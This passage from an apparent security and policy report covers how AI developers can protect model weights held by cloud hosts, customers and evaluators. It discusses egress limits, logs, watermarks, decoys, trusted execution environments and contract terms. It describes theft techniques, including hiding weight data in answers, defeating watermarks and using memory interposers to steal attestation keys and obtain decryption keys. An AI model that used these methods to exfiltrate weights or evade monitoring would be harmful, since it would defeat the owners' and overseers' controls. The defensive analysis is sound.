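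The method doesn't cover stolen drives or signals hidden in the timing of replies. The tests also didn't include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text for the large one to approve. Some versions leave more room for hidden data. Still, for a busy host that serves text, this is the most promising of these controls, because it limits what a thief can hide without cutting off paying users.

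### What a partner should log

Egress limits and output checks both depend on good records. A partner that holds weights should keep at least these:

| Record | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Every time someone opens, copies or decrypts the weights, with the account, version and destination | A copy that nobody approved |
| Data sent each day by each server and to each account or destination | Slow copying that stays below hourly alarm levels |
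| Each prompt and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and code | Data hidden in answers |
| Every change to egress limits, logging or alerts | An insider preparing a theft |

These records are most useful in combination. If a host's outgoing traffic has risen by a fifth since last month but the number and length of its answers have not changed, someone should find out why. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that every application use the model through a narrow interface, with checks there for stolen data. A narrow interface also makes logging easier, because there are fewer places to watch.

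A partner should keep its logs for longer than a theft could take. Under a limit of 10 GB a day, copying a 1 TB model could take 100 days, so a host that deletes its logs after 30 days would lose most of the evidence.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest protecting the logs from tampering with an "inference ledger", a record with linked cryptographic codes that reveal any later change or deletion. They also suggest protecting users' privacy by counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and looking more closely only at users who pass a set threshold. Anthropic requires outside hosts of its models to keep audit logs, and a contract can specify who else may see them.

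Holders should also test these controls. The SL5 draft includes regular exfiltration tests, in which a team tries to get data out. A host could run such a test with a harmless file of random numbers as large as the model and measure how much gets out before anyone responds.

### Marking each recipient's copy

If a developer plants a different watermark in each recipient's copy of a model, it can use the watermark to trace a stolen model to one of those copies. A fingerprint, as used here, is a trait the model already has, although researchers often use the word for planted marks too. A fingerprint can show that a suspect model descends from the developer's, but it can't show whose copy leaked because every copy has the same fingerprint.

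Some watermarks are tiny changes to the weights, which the developer can read only with access to the file. Others are unusual answers that the model gives to secret questions, which the developer can check even if a suspect model is available only as a service.

Brown and colleagues tested the first kind and found it the most promising of their three defences. They hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where a copy was made. Adding the code took a tenth of a second on a single chip, so a developer could mark each server's copy separately. The code could still be read without errors after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but that is a mild test, because the thief in the same paper retrains a compressed model on up to a billion tokens. The researchers don't report whether the code survives that compression, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove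 it.

Tests of the second kind give mixed results. *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on two sets of 5,000 examples. One older mark, HashChain, stopped working entirely, while another, IF, which relies on rare words, still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) used larger sets, one with 52,000 examples, and found that IF was unreliable and that merging (blending the weights with another model's) quickly erased it. The heavier training may explain part of the difference. A vendor's claim that its watermark "survives fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the vendor says how much fine-tuning.

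Newer marks do better, at least in the papers that introduce them. KinGuard's own mark worked nearly 100 percent of the time after merging. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) also resists merging but weakens with more fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after ordinary compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and that most also survived fine-tuning. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that marks described as robust can fail against someone who sets out to defeat them, so watermarks are more likely to catch a careless employee than a professional thief.

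Fingerprints seem to survive ordinary changes better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how models process text internally, and its similarity scores stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 it tested. Some methods that compare the weights directly did worse after heavy fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses designed prompts. It reports recognising 88 to 98 percent of related models after further training or ordinary compression, and wrongly matching at most 0.6 percent of unrelated ones. That error rate still matters in a wide search, since screening 1,000 unrelated models could produce about six false matches.

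A match with a recipient's watermark is good evidence that the file came from that recipient's copy. It doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it on purpose, because an intruder or a subcontractor may have taken the file. The recipient could also argue that the leak happened at the developer, which had the marked copy first. To counter that argument, the developer should record which mark it gave to whom and when, perhaps with an independent party, and delete its own marked copy after delivery. The developer also has to sign each copy separately, because the marks make the files different and a signature for one won't match another.

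The absence of a match is weak evidence that the weights were not stolen. The thief may have damaged the mark, or the developer may never see the stolen model. Miqu's watermark was useful because someone posted the file publicly, but an intelligence service that runs a stolen model in private would give the developer nothing to examine.

### Planting decoys

A decoy can alert the holder while the thief is still in the system. The holder could put a fake weights file next to the real one or leave a fake password on a server. A single attempt to use either is worth investigating. A few fake passwords might have exposed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face earlier.

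The decoy has to be convincing. A file called "weights" that is only a few megabytes won't fool anyone who knows what a model looks like, and a realistic one may take up a terabyte of storage. If a thief does fall for it, an egress limit could keep them copying random numbers for 100 days. The holder also has to exclude backup and scanning software from the alerts, since these programs open every file they find.

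Decoy weight files work best against outsiders. An administrator who runs the real model every day knows which file it uses and can ignore the decoys. To catch insiders, the security team would have to place decoys without telling the administrators, which is difficult on machines the administrators control.

There is little public evidence of how often decoys catch anyone trying to steal weights. Anthropic lists them among its monitoring measures but reports no results. Decoys are cheap enough to be worth adding, but a buyer shouldn't accept them in place of an egress limit or proper logs.

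## Running a model on a partner's hardware without exposing the weights

Egress limits, logs and decoys make a copy harder to steal, but the host's administrators may still be able to read it. A developer would rather the partner be able to run the model but not read its weights. The processor needs decrypted weights to run the model, so encrypting the file in storage and in transit doesn't protect them during use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, as too immature for AI models at this scale. Anyone who controls an ordinary server's operating system can therefore copy the weights from memory while the model runs.

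Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never has, and disables the debugging tools that could reveal what happens inside. It can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of what software the TEE is running.

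### How confidential inference works

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs set out a reference design for running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage.

The developer and the host first need a program, the loader, that will decrypt and run the model inside the TEE. A hidden function in the loader could send the weights out, so the developer has to read its source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it. With a reproducible build, each side compiles the same code separately and compares the results. If they are identical, neither side has added anything. Both still depend on the compiler and any outside libraries, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as few dependencies as possible.

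The developer then encrypts the weights and sends the host the encrypted file, which can go into ordinary cloud storage. Security at this step depends mostly on the developer, since a forgotten unencrypted copy would defeat the arrangement. A thief could also take the encrypted file and keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

When the host starts the loader, the hardware calculates a short code from the software in the TEE and signs that code. Any change to the software changes the code. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses a private signing key, which no software can read, into each of its Blackwell chips at the factory. The developer has to trust the chip makers to build the isolation correctly and keep the signing keys secret, and trust that nobody tampered with the hardware on its way to the data centre.

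The loader sends the signed statement to the developer's key management system, which checks that the statement comes from genuine hardware running an approved loader. NVIDIA offers a service that checks evidence from both the graphics chip and the main processor against known good values. The key management system must also refuse loaders that are running in debug mode and old versions with known flaws. Otherwise, an attacker could start an outdated loader, let it pass the check, and take control of it once it has the key.

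Renting the key management system from the same cloud that hosts the model is convenient but risky. An intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and request the key directly, and the cloud company could in principle do the same. A developer can avoid this by running the system on its own machines, but must then build and protect it. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's two highest security levels, the key should never leave a TEE.

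The loader generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the attestation. If the check succeeds, the key management system encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it. Only the loader can decrypt the message, so the host can pass it along without being able to read it.

The loader then decrypts the weights inside the TEE. With NVIDIA's chips, the CPU encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory. Large models need several GPUs, and NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers also encrypt the traffic among up to eight of them. Some other designs connect an ordinary AI chip to a protected processor without encrypting the connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

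Users can still distil a model that runs in a trusted execution environment, because they see its answers. A flaw in the loader could also let an attacker hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The host therefore still needs an egress limit.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation to protect the user's data rather than the model. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only a server running software from Apple's public log can read it, and Apple's staff can't log in to the servers remotely. Apple owns the servers, so it didn't need to protect its weights from an outside host. A similar public log would be useful for protecting weights, because outside researchers could examine the software that handles them.

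### What companies use and what it costs

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all offer confidential computing. Many services built on it mainly promise to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product that keeps prompts and answers secret from the operator of the infrastructure. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes software that checks, on every connection, that the server is running the code and weights Tinfoil has published. Tinfoil acknowledges that confidential computing reduces risk but does not eliminate it.

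The same hardware can hide a model's weights from the company hosting it. Google has sold Gemini for customers' own data centres since 2025, using confidential computing on both Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Anthropic lists protecting its weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference, but in 2025 it said it was still researching and building the technology. The leading developers haven't made public how much they rely on it at their cloud hosts, so a buyer has to ask.

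The slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports larger slowdowns on chips of the same generation. For the older H100, the best recent figures are in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

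| Test | NVIDIA chips | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training a model | B200 | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% |

The H100 figures show the speed lost as a percentage of normal speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent for the same tests because they divide the loss by the slower speed.

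In confidential mode, graphics chips calculate about as fast as they normally do. Most of the delay on a single chip comes from the main processor having to send it many small instructions, each through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that an instruction took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long, but only 4 percent longer when they bundled the instructions in advance. Spreading a model over several chips adds a delay that bundling doesn't remove, because the chips have to encrypt what they send each other.

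A host that refuses confidential computing because it would lose a third of its capacity may just need better software. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity on single H100s and then testing with real traffic. On newer chips with tuned software, the slowdown is now too small to justify leaving a valuable model unprotected.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or alter what passes through.

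*TEE.fail*, a paper from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, describes an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result, so an attacker who records the traffic can't read it directly but can see when values repeat. If the attacker records a program while it uses a secret key, they can work out the key from these repetitions.

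The TEE.fail device extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind many confidential cloud servers. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack takes about three minutes and requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, according to an Ars Technica extract in Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A partner hosting the model already has both kinds of access, which an outsider would find hard to get.

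A thief who steals a machine's attestation key can sign a statement that an approved loader is running in a genuine TEE when neither is true. The developer's key management system would accept the statement and send the decryption key for the weights. TEE.fail demonstrated the main part of this attack on NVIDIA's confidential computing by running work on a GPU outside any TEE while still passing attestation. The attack didn't require breaking the GPU's own encryption, because the keys stolen from the CPU were enough.

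Battering RAM needs only about $50 of parts but works on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then secretly redirects some requests to addresses the attacker controls. On servers with Intel's older SGX, this let the researchers read and change protected data. On AMD servers, it let them make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation.

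SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Buyers may therefore expect more protection than the hardware guarantees when a vendor says that "even the operator" can't read the data. A fix would probably need new chips. Early versions of SGX had stronger memory encryption that resisted such attacks, but it covered at most a few hundred megabytes, far too little for a large model.

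Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let someone with administrator control of an AMD server interfere with programs inside a TEE. AMD released updates to fix it. An attestation can include the version of the processor's internal software, so a developer can refuse to send keys to a machine that lacks such a fix. This check doesn't protect against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

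### When the host owns the machine

Confidential computing is still worth having at a large cloud host. With it, a criminal who steals an administrator's login can't read the weights from memory without also finding a software flaw or persuading someone in the building to open a server. The host can make physical access harder with locked cages, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. Confidential computing also narrows the dispute described earlier over Anthropic's cloud hosts. A TEE protects against most of a host's staff, but much less against a theft approved by senior managers, who can send in a technician and switch off the cameras.

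An on-premises customer is harder to defend against because it can open its own server in private, take as long as it likes, and buy an identical machine to practise on. A TEE would probably have stopped the employee who leaked Miqu, assuming that person just copied a file, but it wouldn't reliably stop a customer that had decided to steal the model. A developer should therefore treat a TEE as protection against a customer's careless or dishonest employees, and choose customers as if they could eventually read the weights.

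Developers can reduce the damage from a stolen attestation key by listing the individual processors at each approved site and refusing decryption keys to all others. An attestation key extracted from a second-hand server then won't work, but one stolen from an approved machine still will, so someone also has to inspect those machines for added hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's chips don't meet that requirement on their own, so a vendor that claims SL4 should be able to explain what else protects the servers.

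### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 goes further, with a whole data centre designed around protecting the model. The facility is divided into strictly separated parts connected by one-way links called data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no hardware for sending a signal back, so an intruder who takes over the software at either end can't reverse the link.

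The design also keeps each component simple by including only the features it needs. This makes it practical to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. RAND applies them to the most sensitive components and to the rules for passing data between the separate parts. An ordinary server has far too much software to check this thoroughly.

Diodes can't remove every way out, because users have to receive answers. Questions can enter through one link and answers leave through another, with a check on each, but a data centre built this way still needs an egress limit. The diodes prevent the outgoing link from being used as a way in, and they leave defenders with far fewer connections to watch.

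The fixed software would be a serious drawback for most commercial services, because developers change their models and serving software often and each change would mean repeating some of the checks. A restricted site also can't easily let an engineer log in from elsewhere to fix a fault. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so there doesn't seem to be a working example to judge the cost from. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft SL5 standard, say governments may have to help close some of the remaining gaps.

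A partner could own such a building, but the developer would have to supervise its construction, because inspecting the software cannot rule out that the builders left an extra cable in the wall.

### The weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has also handed over weights to a customer with unusually good physical security. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. That May, company representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2025), announced that Venado was running the model on a classified network by the end of August. Scientists at the Los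 Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories share it.

The main protection is isolation, since Venado has no connection to the wider internet and a thief abroad can't slowly copy the weights out. The laboratory also already has guards, fences and security-cleared staff to protect its other secrets. Public accounts of the project don't mention a TEE. OpenAI seems to be relying on the laboratory to control who can read the weights, which is reasonable for an institution that has kept nuclear secrets for 80 years, but still requires trusting the holder.

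Isolation doesn't prevent someone inside from carrying a drive out. In 2000, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. Employees with clearances can be careless or disloyal, and one of them could take a model out in a briefcase if it was small enough to be delivered that way.

On-site custody is also inconvenient for both sides. On a classified network, OpenAI can't monitor use or fix the model remotely as it does with its own service, and every new version presumably needs another secure delivery. Vox reports that the move to the secure network cut off researchers on several scientific projects, which is one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026. Few companies could justify this arrangement, and a manufacturer that keeps a server in a locked room gets only a small part of its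 protection.

OpenAI made a different choice for the Pentagon in early 2026. Its agreement covers classified networks, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, keeps control of its safeguards and has its own cleared engineers involved. OpenAI said the aim was to prevent certain uses, such as autonomous weapons, and didn't present the arrangement as a defence against theft. But it also means that the models don't have to run on field equipment that an enemy could capture. The drawback for the Pentagon is that it depends on OpenAI to keep the service running, which Los Alamos largely avoids by having its own copy.

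## What contracts should require

Even a trusted execution environment can't reliably stop a partner that owns the machine from stealing the model, so a developer also needs promises it can enforce. A contract can set out how the partner must protect the weights, who may check that it does, what each side must do in the first hours after a suspected theft, and who pays for the damage.

### Three contracts with different bargaining power

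A developer can demand the most from a holder because it can refuse to hand over the weights. An on-premises customer will usually have to negotiate from the developer's draft. A large cloud host has more bargaining power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Neither company can easily walk away from a deal of that size, so the security terms are probably a compromise.

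Evaluators and data contractors mostly work without a copy of the weights, so their contracts cover accounts, results and leftover files. Hurel and colleagues list contractual controls for evaluators and make both sides responsible for them. The evaluator must pass a security assessment before it gets access. It agrees to report breaches, destroy data when the work ends, and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. It also agrees not to log the model's answers in a way that would help someone distil the model. In return, it can ask for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

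The ban on logging should still let an evaluator keep the transcripts it needs to support its findings, provided it stores them securely for a fixed period and nobody trains a model on them. A data contractor's working files need protection too. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report about an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI.

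A small customer usually accepts its vendor's standard terms online. It can't audit a frontier lab, and letting thousands of customers inspect its servers would make the lab less secure. The customer can still ask for things the vendor can easily provide, such as prompt notice of a theft.

| Contract | What is realistic to demand | What is usually out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and on-premises customer | Almost all the clauses below, including inspections | Full compensation for a stolen model |
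| Developer and large cloud host | A named standard, independent tests, access records for the weights | Unlimited liability; free access to shared data centres |
| Developer and evaluator or contractor | A security assessment, expiring accounts, breach notice, deletion | SL3 across the partner's whole business |
| Large customer and AI vendor | Audit summaries, notice within fixed hours, help with replacement | Its own tests of the systems that hold the weights |
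| Small customer and AI vendor | Written answers, notice of a theft, freedom to leave without a penalty | Changes to the vendor's liability cap |

The bank in the earlier example has no contract with the manufacturer whose copy leaked, and it probably can't rely on the manufacturer's contract with the developer. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), for example, exclude third-party rights. The bank therefore needs its own vendor to promise that every holder of the weights has signed adequate terms.

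### What published terms promise about weights

Mistral, whose Miqu model leaked through a customer in 2024, publishes unusually detailed terms on weights. One set (Mistral AI, 2026) covers customers that run its products on their own machines. Its partner-served terms cover customers that get a model through a cloud provider or reseller, and some of those customers can access the weights. For comparison, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for customers that only send queries to Claude.

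| Subject | Mistral, customer's own machines (March 2026) | Mistral, through a partner (May 2026) | Claude on Amazon Bedrock (August 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of weights | No named standard | The care the customer gives its own similar secrets | No specific term |
| Notice of a leak | Customer tells Mistral immediately, even if it only suspects one | Customer tells Mistral immediately | Customer promptly reports a compromised account |
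| Audit | Once a year, with 10 business days' notice | Once a year, with 30 business days' notice, for own-machine customers of resellers | No specific term |
| Deletion | Mistral can order the destruction of unauthorised copies | All copies within seven days of the contract's end, with a certificate | Confidential information on request, except in automatic backups |
| Liability | Left to the main agreement | Mistral pays at most 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Each side pays at most 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |

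Most duties to report a leak are owed to the developer. A Mistral customer that loses the weights must report the time, the model affected, the nature and impact of the incident, and the steps it is taking. Neither Mistral nor Anthropic promises in these terms to tell its other customers that someone has stolen the model they use. Both must take some care with information that customers give them in confidence, but this does not include the developer's own weights.

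Customers also get no promise that the service is secure. Mistral AI expressly disclaims that warranty in its partner terms, and Anthropic provides Claude on Bedrock "as is".

A customer that stores its own fine-tuned weights in the cloud should also read the host's terms. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, except what AWS causes by breaching the agreement. If an intruder used a hospital employee's stolen password to copy a fine-tuned model, the hospital would probably bear the loss.

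### What counts as weights, and who may use them

A good definition of "weights" covers all of the model's learned numbers in any format, whole or in part, because a thief doesn't need the exact file named in the contract. It includes checkpoints (copies saved during training), adapters (small files of extra weights, which fine-tuning can produce, that change how the main model behaves), compressed and encrypted copies, and versions fine-tuned from the original.

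Contract terms that don't name model weights can lead to disputes. The AWS service terms (AWS, 2026) forbid customers to move software supplied by AWS or its licensors outside AWS's services without specific authorisation. That might cover a model, but a customer's lawyer could argue that a file of numbers isn't software.

Fine-tuned versions cause the hardest disagreement because the vendor and the customer both contribute to them. Mistral AI's partner terms let customers own what they develop, but require them to destroy every customised version of a model when the contract ends. A hospital that had spent months fine-tuning one might be able to keep a separately stored adapter, though it would be of little use without the base model. The hospital should settle what it can keep before it starts fine-tuning. The contract should also treat the adapter as the hospital's confidential information,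 since it may carry traces of patient records.

The next clause requires the holder to keep the weights at listed sites, give access only to listed job roles, use the weights only for stated purposes, and ask in writing before changing any of these. NIST's guide to supply chain security, SP 800-161, supports this approach. According to Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-161 R1* (2026), which reproduces the guidance, agreements should cover both physical and computer access and set rules for remote access, for example by limiting it to certain hours or places.

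Cloud hosts dislike fixed lists of sites because they constantly move work between data centres, so the developer can approve whole regions and ask for notice before the weights go to a new region. The developer should be less flexible about people, and the contract should expressly count the host's administrators as insiders. This would prevent the kind of dispute Anthropic had over its own policy.

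The holder should also agree to maintain the register of copies described earlier and to send it to the developer every quarter, and within two working days on request. Servers load temporary copies to run the model, and these can appear and disappear many times a day. If the parties disagree about how to record them, they can register the group of servers instead of each copy. Mistral AI already has a quarterly reporting clause for customers with usage limits, but it covers things like seats, pages and machines. Adding a count of copies would take little extra work.

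### Standards, subcontractors and inspections

A promise of "reasonable" security leaves a court to decide, after the theft, what would have been reasonable. Mistral's partner terms require customers to protect weights as carefully as their own secrets, so a customer that is careless with both might comply. A separate clause on confidential information sets reasonable care as a minimum but doesn't specify any controls.

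A clearer clause names a standard and the systems it covers. For example, the holder could agree to meet RAND's August 2026 controls for SL3 on every system that stores, runs or can reach the weights, and to prove it before receiving them. Holders will worry about paying for upgrades each time the standard changes. To address this, the contract could fix the version, require a yearly review of it, and give the holder six months to add new controls. The developer would keep the right to withdraw the weights if the holder falls behind.

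The standard must also cover the holder's suppliers. A flow-down clause requires the holder to put the same duties in writing for any subcontractor that can reach the weights, name each one in advance, and take responsibility for its failures. The NIST guidance repeatedly calls for such clauses and recommends that main contractors pass its controls down to the relevant lower tiers. A large host won't renegotiate with its cleaning company for one client, so the clause should cover only suppliers with a possible route to the weights. It can also accept an equivalent standard that a supplier already meets.

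Flow-down matters to customers because the company they pay may not be the one that protects the model. In older cloud terms, Mistral AI told customers that their cloud provider was solely responsible for the infrastructure, including the model's security. A customer that read only Mistral's promises would have overlooked the company responsible for securing the model.

Inspection rights let the developer check whether the holder is meeting these requirements. A strong clause allows an independent audit of the systems that hold the weights, along with an exfiltration test like the one described earlier, once a year and after any serious incident. It gives the holder 30 days to fix any serious problems.

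Mistral's two sets of terms give it different audit rights. The March terms let it check compliance with the whole agreement at ten business days' notice. The May terms require 30 business days' notice, which gives the customer six weeks to fix or hide problems. They also state a narrower purpose for the audit, which is to check compliance with the licence and the end-of-contract duties. This doesn't include the clause on protecting weights. The same terms forbid customers to run penetration tests (simulated break-ins) on Mistral's products, so a customer that wants to test its own installation should get written permission first.

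Hosts often refuse to let one client test a shared system, because the test could disrupt other clients or expose their data. A host can instead commission one independent test and share the results with all its clients. A customer can use a similar compromise with an AI vendor that won't disclose technical details. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm suggests that such a vendor should provide a third-party security review, place the material with a neutral party, or share it in stages under stricter confidentiality. The firm also warns that a vendor's own assurances may not be enough in serious litigation.

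Between inspections, the developer depends on records. NIST points out in its guidance that an organisation can monitor its own systems continuously but not a supplier's, so the agreement has to specify what information the supplier will share. The holder could send daily totals of outgoing data and a list of everyone who opened the weights, keep the full logs for a year, and hand them over within 24 hours of a suspected theft. The holder may reasonably object that the full logs contain users' private prompts, but the daily records don't need to include prompts, and investigators can start with pseudonymous logs.

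### Ending access and deleting copies

Every account and key should expire on a fixed date, no later than the end of the contract. According to the Secure Controls Framework, NIST's guidance applies this limit to contractors' accounts and reserves powerful accounts for vetted staff. Hurel and colleagues add termination procedures and a search for dormant accounts. Projects often run late, and people then press for open-ended access. The contract can let a named manager at the developer extend an account by two weeks at a time, so that the account closes if nobody renews it.

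When deletion is required, the holder should erase every registered copy, including backups, within seven days and have a senior manager sign a certificate that lists each copy and the date and method of its deletion. The developer should destroy its decryption keys at the same time. Seven days is realistic, since Mistral AI already asks for it.

Backups are usually the hardest point to agree on. Anthropic's Bedrock terms allow either side to keep confidential information in automatic backups as long as it stays confidential. That rule is practical for emails, which are hard to remove from a backup one by one, but it would be a bad rule for weights because an old backup could hold a complete model that nobody is monitoring. The holder should keep weights out of its general backups from the start, since it can always get a fresh copy from the developer.

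### Who pays

Most vendors cap their liability. Under the Bedrock terms, a company that spends $2,000 a month on Claude could recover at most $24,000 for most claims. The terms also exclude lost profits, lost data and the cost of a substitute service, which are among the most likely losses from a theft. The customer would first have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, and Anthropic made no promise about protecting the weights.

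An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Anthropic and Mistral both offer one for claims that their products infringe intellectual property. These indemnities wouldn't help a customer whose AI agent followed a prompt injection that a thief had developed on a stolen copy of the model.

Mistral's partner terms lift the liability cap for breaches of confidentiality by either side. This helps a customer if Mistral leaks the customer's information, but because the weights are Mistral's own secret, the exception mainly exposes the customer to unlimited claims if it leaks them. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Mistral removed a similar exception from its general commercial terms in August 2026. That summary is machine-written, so a buyer should check the current terms.

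A holder and developer can agree on a separate, higher liability cap for weight theft, backed by insurance, and no cap for deliberate theft or a knowingly false deletion certificate. A customer with some bargaining power can ask the vendor to pay for retesting, redoing fine-tuning and sending legal notices if a theft forces the customer to change models.

The two sides will argue mostly about the size of the cap, and no realistic figure would cover the loss of a leading model. According to Anthropic's filing, it will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available. A cap of 12 months' fees would be about $37 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion, so the cap would be under 4 percent of the company's value. The comparison is rough, because a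 company is worth more than one model.

A high liability cap is worth even less when the company holding the weights is small. A manufacturer with $50 million in assets can't pay $5 billion in damages, even if it signs a contract promising to. The developer is better protected by requiring stronger security from such a partner, or by not sending it the weights.

### After a suspected theft

The duties after a theft should start when someone has good reason to suspect one, because proof may take weeks. OpenAI needed ten days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Mistral AI's March terms rightly include suspected access to the weights. They require "immediate" notice, but the parties can argue about what that means, so a fixed number of hours from the first credible alert is easier to enforce. The deadlines below are suggestions, and any legal reporting deadline also applies.

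| Time from first credible alert | Who acts | What the contract should require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | Holder | Preserve logs and the contents of affected servers' memory; stop automatic deletion |
| 4 hours | Holder and developer | Block outgoing connections, cancel exposed credentials and stop releasing decryption keys |
| 24 hours | Holder | Notify the developer, even if important facts are missing |
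| 72 hours | Developer or vendor | Tell affected customers what the thief took or may have taken |
| Every week | Holder and developer | Share new findings until the investigation ends |
| 30 days | Holder | Deliver a written account of the cause and the repairs |
| 90 days or more | Developer or vendor | Keep supporting customers while they move to a replacement |

Preserving evidence can conflict with cutting access. Turning off a server stops the copying but erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's tools. The holder should normally disconnect the server from the network and leave it running. If data is actively being taken, the holder should disconnect first, even if some evidence is lost.

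The holder also has a conflict of interest, since its own logs may prove that it broke the contract. The contract should require it to send a copy of the evidence to an independent investigator within a day or two. The article on Mondaq recommends evidence-preservation terms for customers too. Without records, a manufacturer whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects may be unable to tell whether someone attacked the tool or the model got worse.

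The first notice to the developer can follow Mistral's list of four items. The March terms also require the customer to take, at its own expense, any reasonable steps Mistral requests to limit the damage. A holder might accept this if its own failure caused the leak, but it should ask to share the cost if a fault in the developer's software caused it.

Customers need somewhat different information:

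- which model and version the thief took, and when
- whether the thief got the decryption key as well as the encrypted file
- whether the theft included customers' fine-tuned weights, adapters, prompts or records
- whether the stolen credentials opened anything else
- what the vendor is changing, and what it doesn't know yet

Vendors may want to wait until they are certain of a theft before giving notice, partly because an early notice could warn the thief or frighten investors. A delay makes sense if the police ask for it in writing and the contract limits how long it can last. Fear of alarming investors is a poor reason to delay, because attackers could be testing prompt injections on the stolen model in the meantime.

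Existing terms give customers little protection if the vendor withdraws the model. Mistral AI promises partner customers six months' notice before it discontinues a product, but it can suspend access immediately if continued use could cause harm. Anthropic can suspend Claude on Bedrock if it reasonably believes the service is under attack or at risk, and it isn't liable for the customer's losses. A customer that depends on a model should ask for 90 days of continued service with extra filters, early access to the successor, and help repeating any fine-tuning on it. The vendor will want, and should get, an exception for cases where keeping the old model running would be dangerous.

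### What a customer should do on receiving notice

The customer should first find every system that uses the affected version. Some will be inside products from other suppliers, so it may have to ask them. It should also ask the vendor whether the stolen material included the customer's data or fine-tuned weights. If it did, the customer should treat the incident as a possible leak of its records and call its lawyers that day, because legal deadlines may already be running.

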